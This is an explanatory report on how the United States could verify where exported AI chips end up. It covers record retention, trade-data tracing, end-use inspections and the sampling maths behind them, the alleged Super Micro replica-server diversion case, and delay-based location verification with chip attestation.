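The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be retained* lists the documents that companies must keep for BIS, including contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records. BIS's *Period of retention* requires companies to keep them for five years from the latest of the export, any *known* re-export, transfer or diversion, or the end of the transaction. A separate rule on export filings, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires everyone involved in a shipment, including the carrier, to keep documents about it for five years from the date of export.

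The word "known" can change how long a company must keep its records by several years. Suppose the server maker ships the servers and completes the sale in November 2026, and the cloud company sells half of them in 2029. If the server maker hears about the resale, it must keep its records until 2034. If it doesn't, it can normally destroy them in November 2031, even if BIS starts looking for the servers a month later. Chips can easily stay in use for more than five years, so BIS could lose the evidence of where they first went while they are still useful.

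### Longer chains of sellers

Many chips pass through more companies than in this example. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on Grunewald's earlier *How banned AI chips end up in China*, name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the main distributors, which usually sell to resellers and rarely to the final customer.

Every sale adds another company whose records an auditor needs. If four companies in a row can each document 95 per cent of the chips they passed on, and the gaps are random, only 81 per cent of the chips will have a complete trail. Avellar and Grunewald think following every chip this way is infeasible. They would mainly use the records to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers. That would leave out later sales by resellers, an obvious source for smugglers.

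There is also no US export filing when chips go directly from Taiwan to Malaysia or are sold within the United States. The Wire China describes a Houston case in which an alleged smuggling ring operating inside the United States tried to send about 7,000 chips to China. Two defendants have pleaded not guilty. If a smuggler poses as an American customer, the seller's records show an ordinary domestic sale, and any export filing comes later, from the smuggler.

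### Why shipments don't add up to stock

Export filings record chips that left for a customer. To work out how many the customer has now, an investigator also needs to know how many it has since parted with:

chips held now = chips delivered − chips resold − chips returned − chips scrapped or lost

The export filings help only with the first term. The other events happen abroad, mostly without any US filing, so the total BIS can calculate for a customer from the filings rises with each shipment and never falls. If the cloud company closed its data centre and sold everything in it, the total would stay the same.

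Repairs also distort the total. If a customer sends back 300 faulty chips and receives 300 replacements from the United States, the filings could show 10,300 chips going to a site that never held more than 10,000. An investigator who relied on the filings would wrongly conclude that 300 chips were missing.

### Reconciling 10,000 chips

Suppose the cloud company in Johor receives 25 of these consignments over two years, 10,000 chips in total. An auditor compares the server maker's list of serial numbers with the cloud company's inventory and visits the data centre.

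| What the auditor finds | Chips | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Installed, with matching serial numbers | 7,600 | The chips were there that day, if the labels are genuine |
| Resold, with an invoice and delivery note | 1,200 | The company has named another holder |
| Returned as faulty | 300 | The company says it sent them for repair |
| Unexplained | 900 | Nobody has yet shown where they are |
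| Total | 10,000 | |

The sale papers explain why 1,200 chips have left Johor, but they don't show where those chips are now, so the auditor has to repeat the check at the new holder. Suppose the new holder is a firm in Penang that has 1,000 of the chips installed and says it sold the other 200 to a company in Jakarta. The auditor has now seen 8,600 chips and needs records from Indonesia to find those 200.

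The papers don't make the resale lawful either. If the resale needed a licence and the cloud company never applied for one, the papers would be good evidence against the company.

The 300 returns look high. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where about 0.45 per cent a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 90 replacements in two years, and fewer if they arrived gradually. A bad batch or poor cooling could explain the difference, and one centre's failure rate may not apply elsewhere. But a company could also sell chips secretly and then write them off as faulty, so the auditor should compare the 300 serial numbers with the repair depot's records.

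The 900 unexplained chips could have many innocent explanations. They might be in a warehouse, on a lorry or waiting for a new building. The inventory might also be wrong. If it listed 100 eight-chip boards as 100 chips, that mistake alone would account for 700 of the 900.

If nearly all of the 900 chips came in the last two shipments, they are probably still awaiting installation. If they arrived 18 months ago and the company has since ordered more, it should have to account for them. The auditor could then ask for storage bills and insurance policies, which an honest owner of chips worth about $30 million should have, and look for unexplained payments into the company's accounts.

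The gap gives investigators a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove diversion, just as the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres didn't by themselves prove that any had gone to China. Even if the company never finds the 900 chips, they could be with an undeclared customer in Malaysia. Finding a chip with one of the missing serial numbers in a Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence, but only about that chip, and it wouldn't show who sent it there.

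### Tracing chips through public records

Researchers outside government can't demand a company's invoices or inventory, so they start from records that anyone can read or buy. In a September 2026 study, C4ADS used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and corporate data, and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for about $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

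The chips were often a small part of a large order, and the sellers were often regional resellers that Nvidia hadn't authorised. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) cites the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute that awarded a contract for four A100s to an unauthorised supplier.

A contract like this one names the end user, which is usually the hardest fact for outsiders to learn. It gives much less information about how the chips reached China. The United States has restricted A100s since October 2022, but these four could have entered the country legally before then and sat in a reseller's stock. C4ADS also lists a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for ten gaming cards and two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The university hadn't yet awarded that contract, so the document shows only that it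 wanted the chips.

The same problem arises with a newer purchase. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026) reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has deep ties to China's military, bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000. The purchase record is strong evidence that a blacklisted buyer got the chips. But some H200s had entered China under US licences by then, so the record doesn't show whether somebody smuggled these two in or a licensed customer passed them on.

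Other searches of procurement records have covered far more documents. In 2024, C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 for *The New York Times* and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. He concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped the Chinese military from getting advanced American chips. WireScreen has a commercial interest in showing what can be learned from such records, though the ones Costello used came from official Chinese sources.

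In trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one eight-chip server. At $34,000 a chip, the average price of Megaspeed's imports, the 50 shipments would contain about 400 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The study is good evidence that these routes exist, but it can't show how many chips move along them.

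All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, did similar work on a smaller scale. It found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060. The trade records listed the sender, the recipient, the goods and their value. In one case, a Vietnamese company, Etron Vietnam Technologies, sent 8 and then 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong. The group linked Etron to a Chinese company through a shared website, which suggests who controls Etron but doesn't prove it.

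Trade data depend on what the sender wrote on the declaration. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it would have missed a server declared as tea or as an ordinary computer. The method is best at finding smugglers who describe their goods accurately, and probably worst at finding the largest and most careful ones. It can also produce false alarms if a sender names a chip when describing an accessory for it.

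Investigators could use serial numbers to connect one shipment with the next, but trade records rarely include them. In 2024, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent "similar server hardware" to Beijing. C4ADS couldn't tell from the records whether these were the same servers. It is also hard to use such records to link a shipment to Hong Kong with a university's later purchase from a mainland reseller. An investigator who obtained a serial number from the university could ask Nvidia which customer had first bought the chip, but a Chinese university has no reason to provide one.

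### Trackers in the boxes

Location trackers are a more direct way to follow shipments. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), an August 2025 Reuters story republished by The Nation Thailand, reported that US authorities had secretly put them in some shipments of advanced chips. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities did this only for selected shipments under investigation.

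Five other people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, usually in the packaging, according to the report carried by BusinessDay. In one 2024 shipment of Dell servers, sources described large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers, The American Bazaar reported. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone, according to Fortune (2025). Reuters couldn't establish how often the authorities had used the trackers or when they had started using them. US agents have tracked other controlled goods this way for decades, including aircraft parts.

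A tracker can show that a box declared for Malaysia went on to Shenzhen. It also works in transit and in warehouses, where a chip is switched off and can't report its own location. But a tracker in the packaging is no longer useful once someone throws the packaging away, and a smuggler can search for one hidden inside a server. Trackers also can't show who uses the chips after installation.

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* says that the government needs a warrant or the company's consent to track a private shipment. With a warrant, it can do so without the company's knowledge, which is consistent with Dell's statement that it was unaware of any trackers. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, but somebody else could have put them in the boxes.

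Because trackers require a warrant, they are better suited to building a case against a known suspect than to monitoring the whole trade. Like the cases that prosecutors uncover, the tracked shipments aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common diversion is.

### A central register of chips

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners. Nvidia and other makers could enter each chip when they sell it, and later sellers could report each change of owner, much as CNAS proposed. BIS could then compare different companies' accounts of the same chip.

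In the Johor example, the register would have shown the sale of the 1,200 chips when it happened. If the firm in Penang hadn't confirmed receiving them, BIS could have asked about it within days. The 900 unexplained chips would still be registered to the cloud company, so it would be clear that the company had to account for them, even though the register wouldn't show where they were.

BIS could also notice conflicts that no single company can see. For example, if the same serial number appeared in two data centres' inventories, at least one inventory would be wrong.

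The register would have the same main weakness as licensing files, because a dishonest owner could sell chips without reporting it. Avellar and Grunewald also doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate. Chips already abroad are also a problem because the owners with the most to hide are the least likely to register them. Makers' sales records could help identify the chips that nobody has registered.

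Avellar and Grunewald don't estimate what the register would cost, but by a rough calculation, most of the work would be investigating reports that don't match other records. Suppose the register covered 10 million chips and a tenth of them changed hands each year, in lots of 100. That would mean 10,000 reports a year. At half an hour each, they would take companies 5,000 hours, or the work of about three full-time employees. If 2 per cent of the reports didn't match and each mismatch took two weeks to investigate, BIS would need about nine full-time investigators. If the chips changed hands in lots of 10 instead, both staffing figures would be ten times as high.

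The register would also have to be kept secure. It would show who owns much of the world's advanced computing power, information that cloud companies consider commercially sensitive and foreign intelligence services would like to have. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's existing technology as outdated, so BIS would probably need a new system before it could safely hold such data. BIS could limit the burden at first by registering only new shipments to the five countries in the November 2026 licence requirement. It would then learn how often the records disagreed before asking the whole industry to report.

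## Inspecting the chips after delivery

Records can show that 200 servers reached an address in Johor, but somebody has to visit to learn whether they are still there. US officials call such a visit an end-use check. A *pre-licence check*, done before BIS decides on an application, tests whether the buyer exists and could use the goods. A *post-shipment verification* tests whether the goods arrived and stayed where they should be. Commerce OIG (2026), the Commerce Department's internal auditor, describes these checks as BIS's way of preventing diversion abroad.

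### How a check works

Officials can visit only a small fraction of buyers. They may pick a company because of an odd detail in a licence application, an unusually large order or a tip-off. American officials have no power to search buildings in other countries, so the company has to agree to the visit, and often the host government does too. Companies mostly agree because BIS can restrict their future purchases.

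Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for inspecting AI chips that BIS or a private auditor could follow. Before the visit, the company sends its licence, end-use statement, list of serial numbers, rack map and delivery logs, along with the names and credentials of everyone who will show the inspectors round. On arrival, the inspectors confirm that they are meeting those people. They count the equipment, pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the records. They also look for labels that someone has moved, and test whether the equipment works. Afterwards they file photographs marked with the time and place, and a report that lists the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

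An inspector can learn something even without a good list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a company has bought thousands of servers and its only site is one floor of an office block, the building alone is reason to investigate.

If the goods are missing, BIS can demand documents, refuse further licences, refer the case to prosecutors or put the company on the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS added 32 organisations to the list, 23 of them in China, for reasons that included evading its end-use checks. Inconclusive checks can also lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake, according to the text of a House bill on congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation.

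### How many checks BIS can make

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. The agency processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check. These figures cover all controlled goods, including AI chips.

BIS's own officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. There were 11 such officers in 2025, according to congress.wiki. That works out at nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week, on top of their work with foreign governments and companies. An officer might have time at that rate to confirm that one machine tool is in a factory, but sampling 60 chips in a large data centre would be much harder.

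The bill would require at least 20 officers abroad. Nine more officers working at the same pace could make about 1,300 extra checks a year. BIS has reported a large increase in enforcement staff in 2026, but that doesn't show how many have gone overseas.

Other officials do the remaining checks, and their training is uneven. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that International Trade Administration staff were doing some checks on exported firearms without guidance from BIS. GAO wasn't confident that these staff were qualified or impartial. The doubt about impartiality is reasonable, since the International Trade Administration's main job is to help American companies sell abroad.

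BIS's funding has grown faster than its number of officers might suggest. It roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million, and the number of funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO. For fiscal 2026, BIS (2025) requested $239 million for defence-related work alone, about twice the 2024 amount, and called end-use checks a critical element of that work. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million for the whole agency for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this wouldn't fully close the gap between BIS's resources and what its work requires.

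### Visits in China

China's government controls these visits much more than most governments do. Under a 2004 understanding between the two countries, American officers request each visit from China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges it and sends its own officials along. The Americans therefore can't arrive unannounced, and a company would have time to borrow servers to show them.

The ministry can also fail to arrange a visit. In October 2022 BIS responded by setting a deadline. If a government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to its Unverified List, which restricts what the company can buy. After another 60 days, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List. The deadline gives a Chinese company that wants American goods a reason to press its government to schedule the check. It doesn't help with smuggled chips, because their holders never told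 BIS they had them.

The licensed sales of H200s make these limits more important. Several conditions on those sales concern what happens at the buyer's site, where American inspectors can check them only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

### What a sample of 60 can show

An inspector at a large site doesn't have to examine every chip. Suppose that 5 per cent of the chips on the list are missing, and the inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see each one. Every pick has a 95 per cent chance of being present. The chance that all 60 are present is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

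1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The size of the stock hardly affects this result, provided it is much larger than the sample. Sixty picks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. The share that is missing matters a great deal:

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 60 picks find a gap | Picks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

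If each check takes ten minutes, two inspectors can finish 60 in a working day. They would need most of a week to have the same chance of noticing that 1 per cent of the chips were missing. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, so inspectors could find nothing missing in a sample of 60 even after a fairly large theft.

The picks must also be spread across different servers, because smugglers usually take whole servers, each with eight chips. If an inspector saves time by opening eight servers and reading all 64 serial numbers, that counts as only eight picks, and the chance of detecting that chips are missing falls to about 34 per cent.

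The calculation assumes that the list is complete. If the operator has sold 500 of its 10,000 chips and hands over a list of the other 9,500, an inspector who samples from that list will find every chip and miss the sale. The inspector should therefore draw the sample from the suppliers' delivery records and make the operator account for any chips that have left.

It also assumes that the inspector picks the racks at random and on the spot, since an operator given the choice will pick full ones.

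Finally, it assumes that the chips on the racks are genuine. Suppose the missing 5 per cent have been replaced with replicas. If the inspector recognises half of the replicas he sees, 60 picks will expose the fraud 78 per cent of the time. If he recognises one in ten, the figure is 26 per cent. If he recognises none, even examining every chip in the building will not expose the fraud.

### The Super Micro case

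In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men over an alleged scheme that involved replicas of this kind. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company isn't a defendant. Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its own rules and that it is cooperating with investigators, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*.

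The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a South-East Asian company, called Company-1 in the court papers, bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say that Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, that they went from there to Company-1, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors trace at least $510 million of the servers to China.

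As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly helped manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space.

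The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with replica servers for an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer, Super Micro, after the real ones had already gone to China. The Justice Department says there were thousands of these "dummy" servers, which looked like Super Micro's products but didn't work.

Some of the same replicas reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they put on the replicas and their boxes. One of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit, according to Avellar and Grunewald. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Sun is also accused of lying to a Commerce officer during the inspection. The Justice Department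 described only "an attempt to pass" the inspection, though some press accounts say the replicas fooled the inspectors.

If the allegations are true, an inspector could have trusted only Super Micro's list of the servers it had sold. The stickers were useful to the defendants because they matched that list. The checks were vulnerable because the people under inspection influenced who did the auditing and what the auditor saw, and because a serial number on a sticker can be moved to another box. A larger sample wouldn't have helped much, since an inspector who can recognise a replica needs to examine only a few servers in a warehouse full of them, and examining more doesn't help an inspector who can't.

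### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea doesn't prove the case against the others. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware reported that the judge had set the trial for 2 November, but it has apparently moved to March 2027. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) is the only source for the new date, and attributes the delay to a grand jury subpoena that Super Micro had received. Chang is still at large.

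On 8 December the prosecutors added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao's companies were allegedly a front for orders meant for Megaspeed and buyers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The Justice Department says one of those companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is a fugitive. Megaspeed isn't one of the three defendants, and it has denied sending chips to China.

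The new charges also matter for the estimates of smuggling, because Epoch AI counted Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, which together make up most of its list. If Megaspeed was behind some of the Super Micro orders, the list may count some chips twice. The overlap could be small, since the Megaspeed entry is based on chips the company itself imported.

### Switching the servers on

Plugging in the replicas in the warehouse would have exposed them as fakes. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then confirming each chip's identity while it is running. This second step uses attestation, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Neither a sticker nor an older chip with a new label could pass this check.

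An inspector can learn more from a few such tests than from a long day of reading labels. If nine tenths of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, three random picks will include at least one replica 99.9 per cent of the time, and the test will expose it. If only 5 per cent are replicas, the inspector again needs about 60 picks, and each takes longer than reading a label because somebody has to unpack and start the server.

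The inspector may also be unable to turn the servers on in a warehouse, because an eight-chip H100 server needs more power than an ordinary socket there can supply. He could bring a suitable power supply, or have a few servers taken to a data centre and stay with them on the way. An easier first step would be to weigh a server, since whoever built a replica may not have matched the weight of a real one.

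The inspector also has to make sure the reply comes from the machine in front of him. Otherwise a fake server could pass his question over the network to the genuine chip in Shenzhen and return its answer. Unplugging the network cable and connecting the server directly to the inspector's computer should prevent this. The check then shows that the chip was in the room that day, but the operator could still sell it the next week.

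### Visits by the seller

Nvidia and the server makers can send far more people than BIS can, and their engineers know what the equipment should look like. In Taiwan, buyers of more than eight servers must accept a visit from sales staff and technicians from both Nvidia and Super Micro, according to prosecutors cited by Focus Taiwan. The visitors are supposed to inspect the site and verify the intended use.

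The case in which those prosecutors described the rule shows one way around it. Two men from a company called Flying Tiger Technology allegedly planned to export 130 servers that were officially meant for a site run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the men knew the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for that many servers and hid this while asking Nvidia to approve the order. At 10 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed about 1.3 megawatts. A technician who asked to see the site's power contract would have had a good chance of catching the problem.

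A visit by the seller costs the government little, and a customer may accept it more readily than a visit by American officials. But the sales staff on the visit may lose a commission if they find a problem. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse a senior executive of undermining the company's own audits. Company visits are most useful when they give an honest employee a reason to stop a sale, as Nvidia's visit to Megaspeed reportedly did. BIS shouldn't treat a clean report from a company visit as equal to its own inspection.

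### Watching by video

BIS or an auditor can inspect the chips over a video link instead of travelling to the data centre. Fixed cameras cause the centre's owner some disruption at the start and little afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald take the idea from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq.

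Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee can walk through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to turn left, open the third rack and hold up a code the auditor has just read out. Unexpected requests make it harder to play an old recording or generate fake images with AI. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald suggest putting a cryptographic certificate in each camera, so the auditor knows which device sent the pictures, and placing every camera in view of another. They also suggest laser scanners that register movement around the racks, because a cheat would then have to fake two kinds of signal at once.

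These precautions guard against faked footage, but genuine footage of a replica can still look like footage of a server. The auditor should therefore ask the employee to start the machine and run the identity check. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video as medium in effectiveness, below an in-person visit.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also require owners to send chips in for inspection. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would verify the chip and send it back. BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

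No one currently inspects chips this way, but Avellar and Grunewald expect it to be highly effective. The owner doesn't have to let anybody into the building, and the inspector can test the chip on his own equipment. The inspections would need the central register they propose, as well as secure storage and trained staff at each embassy. They suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

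They also argue that the burden on owners would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. The burden depends on how many chips BIS requests. On their figures, an owner of 10,000 chips already swaps about 45 a year, and 60 requests would more than double that work. Five requests would add little work, but would have only a 23 per cent chance of revealing that 5 per cent of the chips were gone. BIS could instead spread 60 requests over all the chips in a country, which would give it a good chance of discovering a widespread problem there but tell it very little about any one company.

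Some newer chips are also soldered to large boards alongside other processors, so the owner would have to send the whole board. And 48 hours may be too long. A smuggler could take a chip out of a server in Shenzhen, fly it to Kuala Lumpur and hand it to a courier there the same evening. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, whose records show where it collected the parcel but not where the chip was that morning. Doing this repeatedly would still be expensive and risky for the smuggler and would keep interrupting the customer's work.

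The table compares the methods. The strength ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's, except for the seller's visit, which they don't rate separately.

| Method | Who bears most of the cost | Intrusion for the owner | Strength | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by BIS or an independent auditor | The inspector, in travel and staff time | High | High | Replicas, if nobody switches them on |
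| Visit by the seller | The seller | High, but familiar to most customers | Depends on the seller's independence | Help from someone at the seller |
| Fixed cameras | Whoever pays for the equipment | Mostly during installation | Medium | Replicas or a false video feed |
| Directed video tour | The owner's staff and the auditor, for a few hours | Moderate | Medium | Replicas |
| Random return request | The owner and the embassy | Moderate | High | Flying the chip back in time |

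BIS could inspect most sites by video and send its few officers to those where the video or the records looked wrong. It could also send them to a small random selection of sites, so that a company whose paperwork looked in order would still have some risk of a visit.

### Buildings that nobody declared

All these methods start from an address or an owner that somebody has given BIS. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq in the 1980s. Its inspectors visited the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons programme, part of which was in other buildings at a site they visited regularly. Avellar and Grunewald attribute much of the failure to a mechanical system of inspecting one facility at a time. The agency later moved to what it calls a state-level approach, which uses many kinds of information about a country's nuclear abilities to decide what to inspect.

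A chip smuggler could easily copy Iraq's method. A company might keep 5,000 chips in a data centre in Johor, open it to every inspector, and run another 5,000 in a building that appears in none of its records. The inspectors would correctly report that everything at the declared site was in order, without knowing about the second site.

BIS has one advantage over the nuclear inspectors, because nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories and the chipmakers know how many they have sold. Iraq could work with uranium that the IAEA had never counted. If BIS compared the number of chips delivered to the company with the number at its declared sites, it would find the 5,000 hidden chips missing.

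The shortfall wouldn't show where the chips were, so BIS would need information from outside the company to find them. Five thousand H100s in eight-chip servers draw about 6 megawatts before cooling, so in Malaysia an investigator could ask the electricity company which of its customers had recently started using that much power. In China, BIS has no such access and would have to rely on procurement notices, informants and intelligence.

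## Reading a chip's location from its own signals

An inspector has to travel to a chip to confirm where it is. If the chip is running and connected to the internet, a server can remotely get some of the same evidence by timing the chip's reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within a few thousandths of a second can't be in Shenzhen. Engineers call this delay-based, or ping-based, location verification.

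### From reply time to distance

The method needs *landmarks*, which are servers whose own locations the operator has confirmed. A single check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the challenge, and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The operator converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

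The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance or reuse an old one. For the conversion, Brass and Aarne use the speed of light in optical fibre in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. That speed is about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance light covers in the time:

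maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the reply takes 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, and a signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip isn't in Shenzhen. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away. That range includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen, so the reply doesn't show whether the chip is in either city.

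| Round trip to Kuala Lumpur | Farthest the chip can be | What the reply rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore, about 300 km away, and everywhere beyond it |
| 5 ms | 500 km | Shenzhen and Hainan, but not Singapore |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Shenzhen, but not the island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | None of these places |

Slow replies are common and usually have innocent causes, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and has to queue. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York went back and forth across northern Europe and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. IAPS also found that round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. By the formula, a reply that takes 356 milliseconds could have come from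 up to 35,600 km away. That doesn't rule out any location, since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

The operator can make a useful reading more likely by repeating the measurement. An unsigned design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that each landmark take several measurements, typically 20, and keep the fastest. Congestion can only slow a reply, so the fastest one is the most informative.

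A cautious operator might replace the 200 in the formula with 300, because radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond and could in principle carry a reply faster than a cable. A 5-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 750 km of the landmark, which still excludes Shenzhen. No signal can travel faster than this limit, but chips whose owners report their location honestly will fail the test more often. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS thought that nearby chips might reply too slowly in more than half of cases. Putting landmarks closer to the data centres would fix this.

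### From a limit to a position

The reply time to one landmark places the chip somewhere within a circle around that landmark. If a chip replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it isn't in China, but the circle also includes Singapore and parts of Sumatra and southern Thailand. With several landmarks, the operator can narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

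To narrow the area further, the operator needs to know how slow the local internet normally is. The landmarks can measure this by timing messages to one another, since the operator knows the real distances between them. The design document cites research that used 80 landmarks to locate computers in Europe with a median error under 100 km. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but half of the estimates were off by more than the median. IAPS also points out that most such research assumed a cloud company quietly moving a customer's data to save money, and a smuggling ring has much more reason to cheat.

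Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Parts of Singapore are less than 20 miles from the data centres in Johor. If the cloud company in the earlier examples moved servers across the strait, it could need a re-export licence, but the timings might hardly change.

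People who control the network around a chip can manipulate the timings. Slowing the replies makes the chip look farther away or its position less certain, which doesn't help a smuggler who has to pass a strict limit. Shifting an estimated position is more useful to him, and IAPS expects that determined and sophisticated adversaries could do it. An operator who only wants to know whether a chip is outside China should therefore rely on the strict limit where possible, even though it is inconclusive for some chips that haven't been smuggled. The estimate can be used to answer more questions, but it depends on assumptions about the network that a smuggler may be able to make false.

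### Which chip replied

The time a reply takes to arrive limits how far away its sender can be. Showing that a particular chip sent it requires attestation, the identity check that would have exposed the Super Micro replicas. Each chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the manufacturer issues a matching certificate that lets a landmark check the signature without learning the key.

Most AI chips can't connect to the internet directly and rely on an ordinary processor in the same server. If that processor could answer the challenge on its own, the landmark would measure the distance to the wrong component. The design document therefore requires the AI chip to sign each message and the ordinary processor only to pass it on. The measurement includes the time the chip spends signing, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance. The two kinds of processor are harder to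 separate in newer products that combine them.

This depends on the key staying secret. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the security specialist James Petrie says that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. Removing it would require highly specialised tools, though a buyer with enough money might get them.

To avoid this risk, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. The idea is attractive because a thief can't copy a physical property the way he could copy a key. But the method may still confuse two chips among a million, and nobody has yet shown how it performs at that scale.

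### Why satellite positioning is a poor substitute

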